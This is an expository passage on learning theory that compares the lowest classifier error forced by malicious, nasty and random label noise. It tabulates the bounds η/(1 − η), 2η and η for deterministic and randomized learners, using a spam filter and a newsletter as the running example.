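Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, studied an adversary who sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace. They proved that this raises the forced error to 2η. Suppose the newsletter makes up 40 per cent of the mail. By changing 20 per cent of the examples, the adversary can put the wrong label on half the newsletters, which again leaves the learner with equal numbers of each label. The learner will then be wrong about 40 per cent of all mail in one of the two cases. Their definition lets the adversary know the learning algorithm, but this strategy doesn't use that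 knowledge, and it changes only labels. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, confirms that the limit of 2η also applies to "nasty classification noise", in which the adversary can't alter inputs. The limit for label contamination is therefore 2η rather than η/(1 − η).

Both limits assume that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A filter that tossed a coin for each newsletter would be wrong about only half of them, whatever the truth was. Blanc works out the lowest error that a learner can guarantee in each case:

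| Noise model | Who chooses the examples | What the adversary can change | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Chance | Inputs and labels | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) |
| Nasty | The adversary | Inputs and labels | 2η | 3η/2 |
| Nasty classification | The adversary | Labels only | 2η | η |

The entry 3η/2 falls to η if the learner knows the input distribution. Kearns and Li say that all their results also hold for classifiers that toss coins, but the first row shows that this one does not hold for them. Blanc adds that the higher limits for fixed answers depend on a single very common input, like the newsletter. If no input is that common, the classifier can toss its coins once, keep the answers, and do about as well as one that tosses them again each time.

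These limits help to show what an attacker gains from seeing the data. An adversary who corrupts a random 10 per cent of the examples (malicious noise) can force an error of 11 per cent, while one who sees the training set and chooses which 10 per cent to corrupt (nasty noise) can force 20 per cent. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap stays about this size for learners that must run in a reasonable time, as long as they have to work for every distribution of inputs. The gap can be much larger for learners designed for one distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, such a learner can withstand many times more malicious noise than nasty noise on some problems.

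Random errors do far less harm. If 20 per cent of all labels were flipped at random, four-fifths of the newsletters would still be labelled correctly, and the learner could follow the majority. With enough data, learners can cope with any rate of random flips below one half.

A learner can also achieve these limits in principle. With enough examples, a learner that picks the rule disagreeing with the fewest training labels will have an error of at most about 2η, whatever the adversary knows. This guarantee covers the average error on new inputs, whereas a certificate covers one prediction. It holds only if one of the learner's rules fits the clean data perfectly, which is rarely true of real data. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may also be computationally infeasible.

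The adversary in the newsletter example doesn't need to know the model, but must know the newsletter's true label, how common the newsletter is, and which training examples are copies of it. The adversary must also be able to change the labels of half of those copies.
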